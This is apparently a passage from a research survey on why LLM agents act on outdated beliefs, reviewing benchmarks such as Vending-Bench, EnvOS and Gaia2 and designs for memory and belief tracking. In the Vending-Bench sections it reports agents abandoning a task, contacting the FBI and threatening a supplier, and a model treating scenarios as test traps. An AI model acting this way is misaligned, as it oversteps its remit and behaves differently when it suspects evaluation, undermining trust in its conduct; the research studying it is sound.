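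Some models also choose bad routes for other reasons, since they died even without notes, when every hole was visible. Even when Sun and Zhang removed exactly the outdated notes, GPT-4o did no better than when it had flagged them itself. The harm from notes also varied. When squares changed during the game, GLM-5.1 died slightly less often with all its notes than with none. The grid showed everything the agent needed, so correct notes could add little, and the experiment can't show whether agents are better off without a memory.

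The updating explanation doesn't fit these deaths well, because the grid shows that the square is a hole and the agent has nothing to work out. Interference could explain them, since the note and the grid give competing values for the same square. The agent could also be planning from a remembered map that it never corrects. In either case, asking the agent to check its notes helps only if it checks them carefully. When GPT-4o reviewed all 64 notes at once before playing, it still died in 66.0 per cent of games, compared with 31.6 per cent when it reviewed them in batches of about ten.

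Sun and Zhang also showed models the current grid as an image. Qwen3.6-Plus found outdated notes about as well as it had from text, with an average score of 0.887, while GLM-5.1's score fell to 0.067. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5 per cent of notes that called a hole safe and 5.0 per cent of notes that correctly called ice safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92.5 and 1.4 per cent, respectively. In one case, GLM-5.1 wrote that the image clearly showed light blue ice where there was a dark hole.

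Sun and Zhang conclude that GLM-5.1 trusted its notes over the image. But it may have been unable to read the image at all, which would also make it flag both kinds of note equally often. In a small trial with images and no notes, it didn't reach the goal in any of 90 games. If it couldn't see the grid, it had only the notes to go on, and its errors are little evidence of how models resolve a conflict between memory and observation.

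### When an agent expects one thing and sees another

An agent can also overlook new information because it expected something else. Wang and colleagues studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In their example, an agent that needs a knife reads that one is on the table, then goes off to search for one. They collected 100 such cases from agents that had learned either from example solutions or by trial and error. Because they picked cases in which the agent overlooked an observation, the sample doesn't show how often this happens.

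For each case, they asked a yes-or-no question about the fact that the agent overlooked. They asked it before the agent's action, after the action but before its result, and again after the result. The answers gave a belief score:

A = y · [(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no with history) − (ℓ_yes − ℓ_no without history)]

Here ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the model's scores for the two answers, and *y* is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Suppose the right answer is yes, and the model scores "yes" two points below "no" with the history but scores them equally without it. Then *A* is −2. A negative *A* means the history pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

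The average score was close to zero before the action and clearly negative once the agent had acted but not yet seen the result. Seeing the result raised the score slightly, but it stayed negative. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. They had chosen cases in which the agent went on to reason as if it hadn't seen the result, which makes the negative final score less surprising. The score just after the action is more informative, because it suggests that the agent formed a wrong expectation as soon as it acted.

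Long histories don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, the problem persisted in 95 per cent of cases, even though little old text remained to interfere and the crucial observation was among the last things the agent had read. When they instead added a correct description of the household, the belief scores became positive and the agents completed more tasks, so the agents could evidently use the right information when it was stated explicitly.

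An expectation that was never true, such as the expectation that there was no knife on the table, isn't strictly a stale belief. The study is still relevant if the same inertia makes agents overlook evidence of real changes. The frozen lake gives some reason to think it does, at least for models that can read the grid.

An agent may also correct one outdated belief but keep another in the same revision. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose written memory says that it is in a bathroom and that a metal pot contains an unknown substance. The agent then observes that it is in a kitchen and that the pot is empty. Its next memory gives the right room but keeps the false claim about the pot, which remains after several more observations of an empty pot. A general failure to read new observations wouldn't produce this pattern.

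### Estimate, verify and update

Wang and colleagues propose a procedure to counter belief inertia. After each action, the agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and then revises a short description of the situation. In the knife example, it might write that it expected an empty table, that it found a knife there, and that it should now pick up the knife. It bases its next decision on the revised description, so it doesn't have to reread every past observation.

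Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction made before the agent takes in the result, but their formula and prompts give the agent the result first, so it has to reconstruct what it expected. This may still help, because the agent has to write down any mismatch before it acts.

In tests on three simulations of household tasks and school science experiments, adding the procedure to DeepSeek V3.2's prompts, without training the model on it, raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points. For agents that already reasoned before every action, the average gain was only 1.9 points, and in one comparison it was a single extra task out of 140. Training small Qwen models to use the procedure raised success rates by an average of 10.4 points. These models had at most about 3 billion parameters, so their larger gains may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger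 and usually reason before they act.

Part of the gain probably comes from the shorter history. On unfamiliar science tasks, a trained agent succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time without the procedure and 70.8 per cent with it. A rival method that summarises the history, without making an estimate or comparison, reached 64.9 per cent. More reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. DeepSeek completed 46.3 per cent of unfamiliar household tasks when it reflected several times before acting and 49.8 per cent with the procedure, which used fewer tokens, but the difference is only about five tasks.

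A description of the situation may also be more useful if it covers what the agent is unsure of as well as what it has seen. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that received a record of what they had seen with agents that also received beliefs about where unseen objects might be. The agents given these beliefs did consistently better on two of the same simulations.

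### Orders that hadn't arrived

Before these controlled studies, agents had already acted on mistaken expectations in a longer, messier task. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business. They ordered stock by email and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, they often assumed the goods had arrived and tried to restock the machine, although the delivery came later in the day.

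The attempt produced an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but some agents abandoned the business instead. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it had closed down, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Some runs with Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini also went wrong after the agent misjudged a delivery. As in the knife example, the belief was never true, because the goods hadn't arrived when the agent decided they had.

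Long histories again explain little. The agents could read only the last 30,000 tokens, and across nine models the day this limit began to apply correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could read 60,000 tokens than when it could read 10,000.

Later models run the business much more successfully, under harder conditions. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer test lasts a simulated year and adds late or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

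Models that earn this much can't often break down when a delivery is late. But the balance doesn't measure how often a model makes mistaken assumptions, and a model can lose money for many other reasons, such as poor bargaining. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

Some newer models' expectations come from knowledge of the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth on the test. The model recalled details of the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include suppliers that cheat or go out of business.

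In the original test, Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake about a delivery. It checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. After the goods came, Haiku kept emailing the supplier every day, threatening legal action and eventually giving one second's notice. Its belief was outdated in the strict sense, because the goods had been missing when it checked. The simulation emails agents when an order arrives, so Haiku could have learned of the delivery from its inbox or by checking the stock again.

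## Agents that never look again at what has changed

In the vending test, Claude 3.5 Haiku remembered its one stock check correctly, but the goods had since arrived. Many stale beliefs may arise this way. The agent remembers the latest value it has seen, and a better memory wouldn't help because the agent hasn't seen the newer one.

Failing to look again may well be the main cause of stale beliefs in the strongest agents. The other three explanations apply only if the agent has received some information about the change, and the best models nearly always use such information when it is explicit, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Guo and colleagues' tests. Suppose a meeting moved to another room an hour ago and nobody told an agent built on a model like these. If the agent sends people to the old room, the simplest explanation is that it never saw the new location.

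### The gap between checking a fact and using it

Security researchers have long known this problem as "time of check to time of use". For example, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and someone swaps the file before the program opens it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) apply the idea to language-model agents, which can read a fact at one step and act on it at a later one. If the fact changes in between, the action can be wrong even though the agent read the fact correctly.

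Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that each needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call depended on something an earlier call had read staying the same. Most tasks like these are therefore vulnerable to outdated information, although the count doesn't show how often a change would happen between the two calls.

In the messaging tasks, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.70 seconds with GPT-4o. When Lilienthal and Hong combined both calls into one tool, the gap shrank to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before requesting the second step. Combining calls works only if the agent has nothing to decide between them. Rewording users' requests to discourage such gaps only reduced the number of plans containing one from 55 to 53.

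On a long task the gap can be much longer, since an agent may read a fact at the start and use it dozens of calls later. In the meeting example, the gap includes all the time the agent spends collecting addresses and drafting the invitation.

### A clinic that moves during the booking

*EnvOS* tests this explanation most directly, using a simulated workplace with email, a calendar, a clinic's booking site and an insurance claims system. At every step the model received the current page, a short memo and a list of its recent actions, not the full history.

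In the clinic task, the agent had to book an appointment that suited the user's emails and calendar. The booking site first showed a session at one location. After the agent received that page, its next request to the booking form triggered a change to the session's location in the clinic's database. The site displayed no notice of the change, but anyone who reopened the session page would see the new location.

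The experimenters ran 16 booking scenarios once in each of three conditions, varying what Claude Opus 5 saw just before it confirmed the booking. It saw nothing extra in the first condition, a reminder to verify the session and a link to its page in the second, and the same reminder and link plus the current location in the third. The table also includes the insurance task, which had no condition with only a reminder.

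| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Opus followed the link in only one of the 16 runs that offered the link but didn't show the new location. When the new location was on the screen, Opus almost always booked correctly, even though it had also read the old one. We would expect this pattern if Opus had simply not known about the move. It also suggests that interference from the old location was weak, although a single old value is a mild test.

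The benefit of showing the location is very unlikely to be due to chance. In 13 scenarios, Opus succeeded with the location shown and failed with the reminder alone, and the reverse never happened. If showing the location made no difference, the probability of a result this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. Correcting for the paper's 12 statistical tests raises this to only 0.003. The difference between the reminder and nothing comes from two scenarios, which is too few to show whether a reminder helps.

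Some of the benefit may come from taking fewer steps, because the display saved Opus a trip back to the session page and a run that used up its 48 actions counted as a failure. The location changed in all three conditions, so the experiment can't show how often Opus would have succeeded without help if the clinic had stayed where it was. In three control runs, an unrelated session moved and the display showed the target session's location, and Opus succeeded each time.

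### An insurance limit that changes before approval

In the insurance task, the agent read a policy and then approved a claim. The right amount was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

The experimenters changed the policy's limit after the agent had received the policy page and then opened the claim form. Suppose someone claims 900 with a deductible of 100, and the limit is 700 when the agent reads the policy. If the limit then falls to 600, the agent should approve 600. If it rises to 1,000, the agent should approve 800, because the claim minus the deductible is now below the limit.

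Without any help, Opus reopened the policy after the change in all ten runs and approved every claim correctly. Sonnet 5 reopened it in one run, got one claim right and used the old limit for the other nine. When the approval page showed the current policy, Sonnet 5 got nine claims right. It also reopened the policy in eight of those ten runs, so the display may have worked partly by prompting it to look.

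Sonnet's improvement is less secure than the clinic result. Its p-value is 0.008 before correction for the 12 tests and 0.078 after, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experimenters chose those 12 tests only after seeing the insurance results, so the correction isn't fully independent of those results. Gemini's improvement just missed the threshold even without correction, with a p-value of 0.063. These figures all come from one run per scenario and condition, so they don't show how much a model's behaviour varies when it repeats a task.

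The scoring also has limits. To test it, a Gemini-based agent designed records of runs with deliberate faults, and the checking software accepted 12 of 39 as clean. The experimenters dispute 19 of the verdicts the agent expected across its test cases. On the real runs, a second program by the same team matched every score, but for the clinic it couldn't independently check that the booking fitted the calendar.

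Opus caught 10 of 26 changes without help across the two tasks, but that total is not representative of either one. The insurance instructions mention the policy "in force at approval", which hints that it may differ from the one the agent read earlier, while the clinic instructions contain no such hint. The tasks also differ in the number of actions allowed, in what the display shows and in whether the agent has to calculate anything. A clinic experiment with Sonnet stopped after 21 of 51 planned runs, so there is no task-by-task comparison of the two models.

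The hint can't fully explain why Opus checked, because Sonnet had the same instructions and the same ten claims and rarely checked. The results are consistent with agents looking again when something suggests they should, with models differing in how strong that suggestion must be.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

The changes in the clinic and insurance tasks were silent. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone where messages, calendar changes and other events arrive while the agent works. The phone's clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In another, the agent must message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes.

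The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The scores for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 come from *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Neither that study nor the one by Froger and colleagues includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The two studies' overall scores aren't comparable, because Froger and colleagues average seven kinds of task and Yang and colleagues average five.

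| Model | Following a long instruction | Adapting to events | Acting on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 55.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.2 | 56.9 | 1.2 |

Adaptation has improved since GPT-5, but these models still fail more than 40% of the tasks that require it. We can't attribute all of these failures to agents not checking for changes. The software inserted notices of important events into the agent's context before its next step, so an agent that failed may well have read about the change. It may then have misjudged the consequences or made an unrelated mistake.

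Much of the poor timing comes from how long the models take to think. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, GPT-5's score on the timed tasks with high reasoning rose from 0 to 34.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's without extended reasoning rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Reasoning just before an action helped agents work out the current state of a locked file, but it also gives that state more time to change.

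Yang and colleagues built a system that adds events to existing tasks for training. The agent gets full notice of some events and partial notice of others, and it discovers the rest only if it checks. The researchers trained small Qwen models on 2,095 successful runs through such tasks. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, improved on several tests of changing conditions, but on Gaia2 its score rose only from 0 to 2.1 per cent for adaptation and from 0 to 1.0 per cent for timing. Yang and colleagues conclude that these models still struggle to recognise outdated information and to decide when to check it again. The 9-billion-parameter model also failed most of the tasks that had no events, so we can't tell from this test how much a stronger model would learn from the same training.

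### Screens that change while the agent is thinking

Even an agent that looks before every action can have outdated information by the time it acts. Two studies from November 2026 measured this in agents that work from screenshots.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, used small tasks such as clicking a balloon that drifts across the screen. They recorded when the screen changed, when the agent received each new screenshot, when its decision became final and when the click arrived. These times distinguish several failures that look the same from outside:

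- The agent never receives a screenshot of an event that comes and goes while it is thinking.
- A newer screenshot is available before the decision is final, but the agent still aims at the balloon's old position.
- The click is right when the decision becomes final, but the balloon moves before the click lands.
- The click arrives after the opportunity has passed.

Only in the second case did the agent have newer information that it could have used.

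Qwen3.8-27B hit the balloon every time when the balloon stayed in place until the agent acted, but missed every time when it kept drifting at 8 pixels per second, even though the model clicked before the deadline. Chen and Wang then kept the model's call and all the timings the same, but had a program move the planned click to the balloon's latest observed position. Every click then hit, so the model had chosen the right action and needed only a more recent position.

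Running the whole model a second time to look again was much less reliable. The table shows the percentage of successful clicks in 100 trials per condition.

| Balloon's movement | Keep the planned click | Run the model again | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump of 96 pixels, then still | 0 | 99 | 100 |

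At the slowest of these speeds, the second look turned a success into a failure because the extra delay made the new click out of date too. The second look helped only when the balloon stopped after one jump. Updating the position required a purpose-built program for each task, and it can't help when the change calls for a different action, such as when a trading signal switches from buy to sell.

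Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, measured how often this happens on ordinary desktop tasks. Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be 1 if action *a* is valid on screen *s* and 0 if it isn't. An action is stale if

v(a, screen observed) = 1 and v(a, screen at execution) = 0

In 100 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, 17.4 per cent of one agent's steps were stale by this measure. Su and colleagues then added a small model that continuously monitored the screen and could interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel an outdated action or signal that a page had finished loading. Stale steps fell to 8.3 per cent.

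The agent's success rate rose only from 66.3 to 68.0 per cent, well within the variation between runs, so most stale steps on these tasks must have been harmless or easy to recover from. On web tasks where screens change more, success rose from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent. But when Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary loop in their own software, its score fell from 39.5 to 33.3 per cent, a larger change than the apparent gain. A second, smaller agent showed no gain on the web tasks.

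### How common undetected changes are

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating how often this happens. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected 3,132 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks and used a language model to sort the 1,995 failures into seven causes. One cause, "environment", includes both disturbances, such as a slow page or a pop-up, and changes that the agent didn't detect. It accounted for 11.3 per cent of failures on web tasks and 17.3 per cent on operating-system tasks.

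Given the number of failures of each kind, these shares imply the category covers about one in seven failures overall. Nearly all the failures in this category came from one of the two models, Claude 4 Sonnet, where they made up 32.5 per cent of failures. (One caption in the paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) Planning errors were more common for both models.

The share due to undetected changes is probably smaller, since the category also includes the disturbances and cases where an agent thought a failed command had worked, and so believed in a change that never happened. But the language model may have classified some missed changes under other causes, such as false assumptions. The tasks also ran mostly in test environments where little happens unless the agent does it, so the figures are a poor guide to a busy office. There is no good estimate yet of how often agents fail at real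 work because they didn't look again.

### When looking again is worth the cost

An agent can't reread everything before every action, so it needs some rule for when to check. Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per minute and that a changed value never changes back. The chance that nothing has changed in *t* minutes is exp(−*rt*), so a value that the agent read *t* minutes ago is outdated with probability

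P(outdated) = 1 − exp(−rt)

If acting on an outdated value would lose *L* and checking costs *c*, then checking pays when

L · [1 − exp(−rt)] > c

which is the same as *t* > −ln(1 − *c*/*L*) / *r*, provided that *L* is larger than *c*. If *L* is smaller, checking never pays.

Suppose the rate is 0.02 per minute (one change every 50 minutes on average), the loss is 50 and the cost is 1. Then *c*/*L* is 0.02, −ln 0.98 is about 0.0202, and checking is worthwhile after about one minute. If the loss were only 5, the agent could wait 11 minutes. If the loss were 50 but the room changed only about once a week, it could wait nearly three and a half hours. An agent will seldom know the exact rate, but a rough guess is often enough because a share price and a meeting room change at such different speeds.

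The rule assumes that nothing changes between the check and the action. If that gap lasts *g* minutes, checking reduces the expected loss by *L* · [exp(−*rg*) − exp(−*rt*)]. Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. At 0.02 changes per minute, a gap that short hardly matters. But if a value changed ten times a minute, it would be outdated 66 per cent of the time when the agent acted, even if the agent had looked immediately before deciding. The rule also has to account for the delay that checking causes, as when the agent missed the balloon after a second look.

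Checking took little effort in the clinic task. If following the link takes two actions and a failed booking wastes all 48 actions, checking saves actions on average when the chance of a change is above about 4 per cent. Even with a reminder, Opus followed the link in only one of 16 runs.

### Does the agent know that facts expire?

Someone who favours the situation-model explanation might reply that the agent fails to look again because its picture of the world is faulty. It represents the clinic's location as a fixed fact, when it should represent it as a fact that was true ten minutes ago and may not be now. Kaelbling and colleagues' ideal agent would grow less sure of the location with every step, and this doubt would lead it to check the page again.

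Opus's behaviour in the insurance task gives this some support, because it suggests that Opus can treat a fact as temporary when the instructions hint at it. Training may also teach agents that facts last. Yang and colleagues point out that many training environments stay largely the same unless the agent changes them. In such an environment, *r* is close to zero and rereading a page wastes effort. An agent that learned that facts last would wrongly assume the same in a real office.

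But an agent that knows a fact may have expired does not always check it. In the clinic task, Opus mostly didn't verify the session despite a reminder to do so. It may have taken the reminder for routine text, or it may have thought a change was possible but not worth checking for. Asking Opus before it books how likely the location is to have changed would help to separate these possibilities. An agent that answers "almost impossible" has misjudged how long such facts last, whereas one that answers "quite possible" and books without checking has failed to act on its doubt.

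Even if the agent knew exactly how quickly facts go out of date, it would only have reason to doubt room 4. To learn about room 7, it has to open the calendar or hear from someone who has. An agent can also hold a stale belief without having made a mistake. With the illustrative numbers above, an agent is right to act on a value it read one minute ago without checking again, even though the value will have changed about one time in fifty.

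## Keeping the current state outside the model

Software or a separate record could give an agent the current state at every step, so that the agent doesn't have to work it out from a long history. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the two models that often lost track of an item in a long log made no errors when they received the final contents of the slots. The difficulty is keeping the record correct, which the main designs do in different ways.

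### Memory stores

When an agent with a memory store reads something new, it typically looks up related notes and then inserts a new note, modifies an old one or deletes one that no longer holds. Suppose the store has a note that the budget meeting is in room 4, and the agent reads that the meeting has moved to room 7. If it modifies the note, only room 7 remains. If it inserts a second note, the store contains both rooms, and a later search may return the old one, much as the model might have used the old room if both had been in its context.

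In *MINTEVAL*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the operations that two memory systems performed on their stored notes. Insertions made up 87.6 per cent of operations in AtomMem and 65.9 per cent in Mem-α, which hardly ever deleted a note. Both systems handle text in large chunks, so they often stored a slightly changed document as new information instead of editing the old note. Insertion is sometimes the right choice, though, because some information is new and a system that deletes old values can't answer questions about the past.

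The test has about 15,600 questions on histories with an average of 86 updates. Lee and colleagues tried seven systems. One gave the model the whole history, two searched the history for relevant passages, and four built a memory. On average, they answered 27.9 per cent of the questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the systems, averaged by type of material.

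| Material | Latest state | Earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Short statements about people and objects | 71 | 31 |
| Changes to computer code | 73 | 23 |
| Revisions of Wikipedia articles | 36 | 23 |
| Conversations with a user | 9 | 7 |

Overall, scores averaged 47.5 per cent on questions about the latest state and 21.0 per cent on questions about earlier ones. The first figure is only a rough measure of how well systems track the current state, because some of its questions ask about something else, such as who first added a file. Scores were by far the lowest on conversations, in which users often reveal a changed preference without stating it.

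Lee and colleagues also separated failures to build a useful memory from failures to use it. For four of the systems, they checked whether the stored notes or retrieved passages contained the evidence needed to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. The evidence was there in 58.3 per cent of cases, so building or searching the memory had failed in the other 41.7 per cent. In a further 25.2 per cent of all cases, the system had the evidence but still answered wrongly. Lee and colleagues call building and searching the main bottleneck, but answering was about equally unreliable, since it failed in about 43 per cent of the cases where the evidence was present (25.2 out of 58.3).

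The changes themselves caused some of the errors. On the short statements, Mem-α's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 60.7 per cent when a question came immediately after a change. The accuracy of a model that read the whole history fell less, from 95.7 to 87.0 per cent.

A memory system may even lower accuracy if the whole history fits in the context. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which can read up to a million tokens, answered more than 80 per cent of questions about single facts correctly from the full history, far more than any memory system did. The main tests used a Qwen model limited to 65,000 tokens, while the Wikipedia histories averaged 195,000. The Qwen model's low scores with the "full" history are therefore weak evidence of how well a model performs when it can read everything.

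### What gets lost in short notes

Patel found a similar drop in accuracy in stronger models. The models read conversations one at a time, rewrote their notes after each, and then answered from the notes alone. The notes were limited to 300 characters, about the length of three short sentences. GPT-5.4's accuracy on changed facts fell from 92 per cent with the full conversations to 77 per cent with notes, and GPT-4.1's fell from 91 to 64 per cent.

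Many of these errors may be forgetting rather than stale beliefs. Patel attributes most of them to notes that had dropped the relevant fact or failed to overwrite it, but both examples in the paper are of dropped facts. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel. Forgetting may do less harm than an outdated answer, because an agent that notices a gap can look the fact up.

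With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68 to 28 per cent when Patel increased the number of conversations from about two to 48. Raising the character limit 24-fold didn't help. Accuracy stayed at 28 per cent because four answers became right and four others became wrong. The added conversations had nothing to do with the changed facts, so the fall reflects the difficulty of keeping the right facts among many others rather than a larger number of updates.

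Frequent rewriting may be part of the problem, because each revision can accidentally drop information. Lee and colleagues found that the MemAgent system generally did better when it read the history in larger chunks and so revised its memory less often.

Patel also tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep better notes. It was trained on 2,000 generated histories and received a reward whenever it answered with the current value. On the 78 real questions, its correct answers rose from 7 (9.0 per cent) to 13 (16.7 per cent). This was a single training run, and the reward was the same for an outdated answer as for a missing one, so the model may have learned to overwrite old values or simply to keep more facts.

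Skill at keeping notes may not carry over to other material either. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the short statements, and it scored 62.9 per cent on them, compared with 36.4 per cent for the untrained model searching the history. On Wikipedia revisions, however, the trained model scored 11.3 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for the untrained model searching the history.

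### A belief state written in words

A written belief state is a single description of how things stand now, which the agent revises, whereas a memory store collects facts that might be useful later. In *ABBEL* (2025), an agent playing a word-guessing game keeps a description of what it has learned about the secret word instead of a record of its past guesses and the feedback on them. It updates the description after each guess and chooses the next guess using only the description. If it leaves out a clue, it can't go back to the earlier feedback to recover it.

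Luo and colleagues add a check against such errors. Their system, PoS, keeps a list of the relevant things, their conditions and the relations between them, along with what the agent still has to find out and do. The agent picks one of these open items, acts on it and drafts a new description from what it observes. The Belief Sentinel, a separate call to the same language model, then looks for contradictions within the draft or between the draft and the evidence. For example, it should flag a draft that describes a microwave as both open and closed. The agent corrects the draft before relying on it.

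The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on LOCA-Bench, a set of 525 computer tasks such as arranging exams and checking invoices.

| Model | Whole history | PoS without the check | Full PoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 44.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 70.9 |

Without the check, a written belief state was no better on these tasks than the raw history. But on ALFWorld's household tasks, it raised Qwen's success rate from 62.7 to 73.9 per cent even without the check. The full system reached 88.8 per cent.

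The household results also suggest that PoS helps agents keep track of change. With Qwen, it matched the best rival method on tasks that only require moving objects. On tasks that also require cleaning, heating or cooling them, it succeeded 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for the best rival. With GLM-5.3, the difference was one task out of 75, so a stronger model had much less to gain. Only the agent changes anything in these households, so the tasks don't test whether PoS would help an agent notice changes made by others.

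### Agents that stop making progress

An agent can have a consistent description and still get nowhere. Luo and colleagues call this belief trapping, and they detect it with a score based on the last eight steps:

health = 1 − *P* · max(*S*, *R*)

Here *P* is the share of items open at the start of those steps that stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the agent returned to an earlier description of the situation. PoS scores things to find out and things to do separately and uses the lower score. It treats the agent as trapped when that score is 0.25 or less. Suppose an agent has one open question, never resolves it, and makes no progress on six of the eight steps. If it rarely returns to an earlier description, the score is 1 − 1 × 0.75, or 0.25, and PoS intervenes. With five such steps, the score would be 0.375, so PoS would not intervene.

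Trapping was common. On RCA-100, where agents look for the cause of a software failure, PoS detected it in 74 per cent of runs with Kimi-K3 and 53 per cent with GLM-5.3. Kimi-K3 was still slightly more accurate, so being trapped for a while doesn't doom a run. The usual form of trapping differed between tasks:

- In ALFWorld, agents most often went round in circles.
- On LOCA-Bench and RCA-100, they mostly kept learning things that had no bearing on the open item.
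- On ClinDiag, a test of medical diagnosis, their beliefs stayed the same in 78 per cent of trapped cases.

PoS chooses its instructions based on the form of trapping and the kind of item that is stuck. In one run, an agent couldn't determine whether an inventory service was slow because of its database or its own processing. PoS instructed the agent to stop repeating searches that hadn't helped and to look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity, revised its belief and submitted the correct diagnosis.

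With Qwen3.7-Plus, these targeted instructions worked better on all four benchmarks than a general prompt to recover. Removing both the detection of trapping and the recovery lowered scores by 2.7 to 15.7 percentage points across the three models. This is good evidence that agents benefit from help when they are stuck, but not evidence about stale beliefs, since the agent in the inventory case had incomplete information rather than outdated information.

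On RCA-100 with Qwen, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the agent that read its raw history. The methods had the same limits on actions but not on tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

### A record that keeps probabilities

A written description can record that a door is open, but it usually doesn't include the probability that the door is still open. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine uses ordinary software to keep a probability for every possible state and update it after each action and observation. The language model receives only the current probabilities, never the history, and chooses the next action.

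Suppose an agent saw that a door was open, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has closed it since. The engine first predicts the present state:

P(open) = 0.8 and P(closed) = 0.2

A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time now reports that the door is closed. The engine multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that report in that state, then scales the results so that they add up to one:

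P(closed) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The agent should now think the door is probably closed, though it would be sensible to check again. A second, independent report that the door is closed would raise the probability to about 95 per cent.

Without the prediction step, the agent would still be certain that the door was open when the report arrived. The numerator would be 0.9 × 0, so the probability that the door was closed would stay at zero however many times the sensor reported it closed. An agent that allows no chance of change can attribute any number of contrary reports to sensor error.

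Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiments hardly test this step, because the hidden state doesn't change in either of their tasks. In the main task, a tiger stays behind one of two doors while the agent listens, and the agent hears it on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games when the engine gave it exact probabilities, and in 32 when it kept its own belief in words, the same number as with no record at all. But the engine's success rate was only 84 per cent in a separate run of 25 games, so its advantage over a written belief is uncertain. On the other task, a larger one about network security, there was no clear difference in scores.

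Someone also has to supply the engine's probabilities, such as how often doors close and how reliable the sensor is. A full table of combinations quickly becomes too large, since six yes-or-no facts have 64 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Software can save space by treating facts as independent, but it then loses connections between them, such as two rooms swapping bookings.

### Clearing old text and blocking outdated edits

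Developers also use simpler methods that don't require a description of the whole situation. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes tool results, oldest first, once the context passes a set length, and leaves a placeholder so that the model can tell something is missing. Anthropic reports that this improved performance by 29 per cent on an internal test of agents that search for information, and by 39 per cent when combined with a memory tool. In a web search test with 100 turns, clearing old results cut token use by 84 per cent and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have filled the context.

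These figures don't show whether clearing prevents stale beliefs, because the feature selects results by age, not by whether they are still correct. A room the agent looked up an hour ago may still be correct after one it looked up a minute ago has changed. By default, the feature also keeps the agent's own tool requests, so a request to save a draft that mentions room 4 would remain. Clearing could still help indirectly, because an agent that can no longer see the calendar entry has a reason to open it again.

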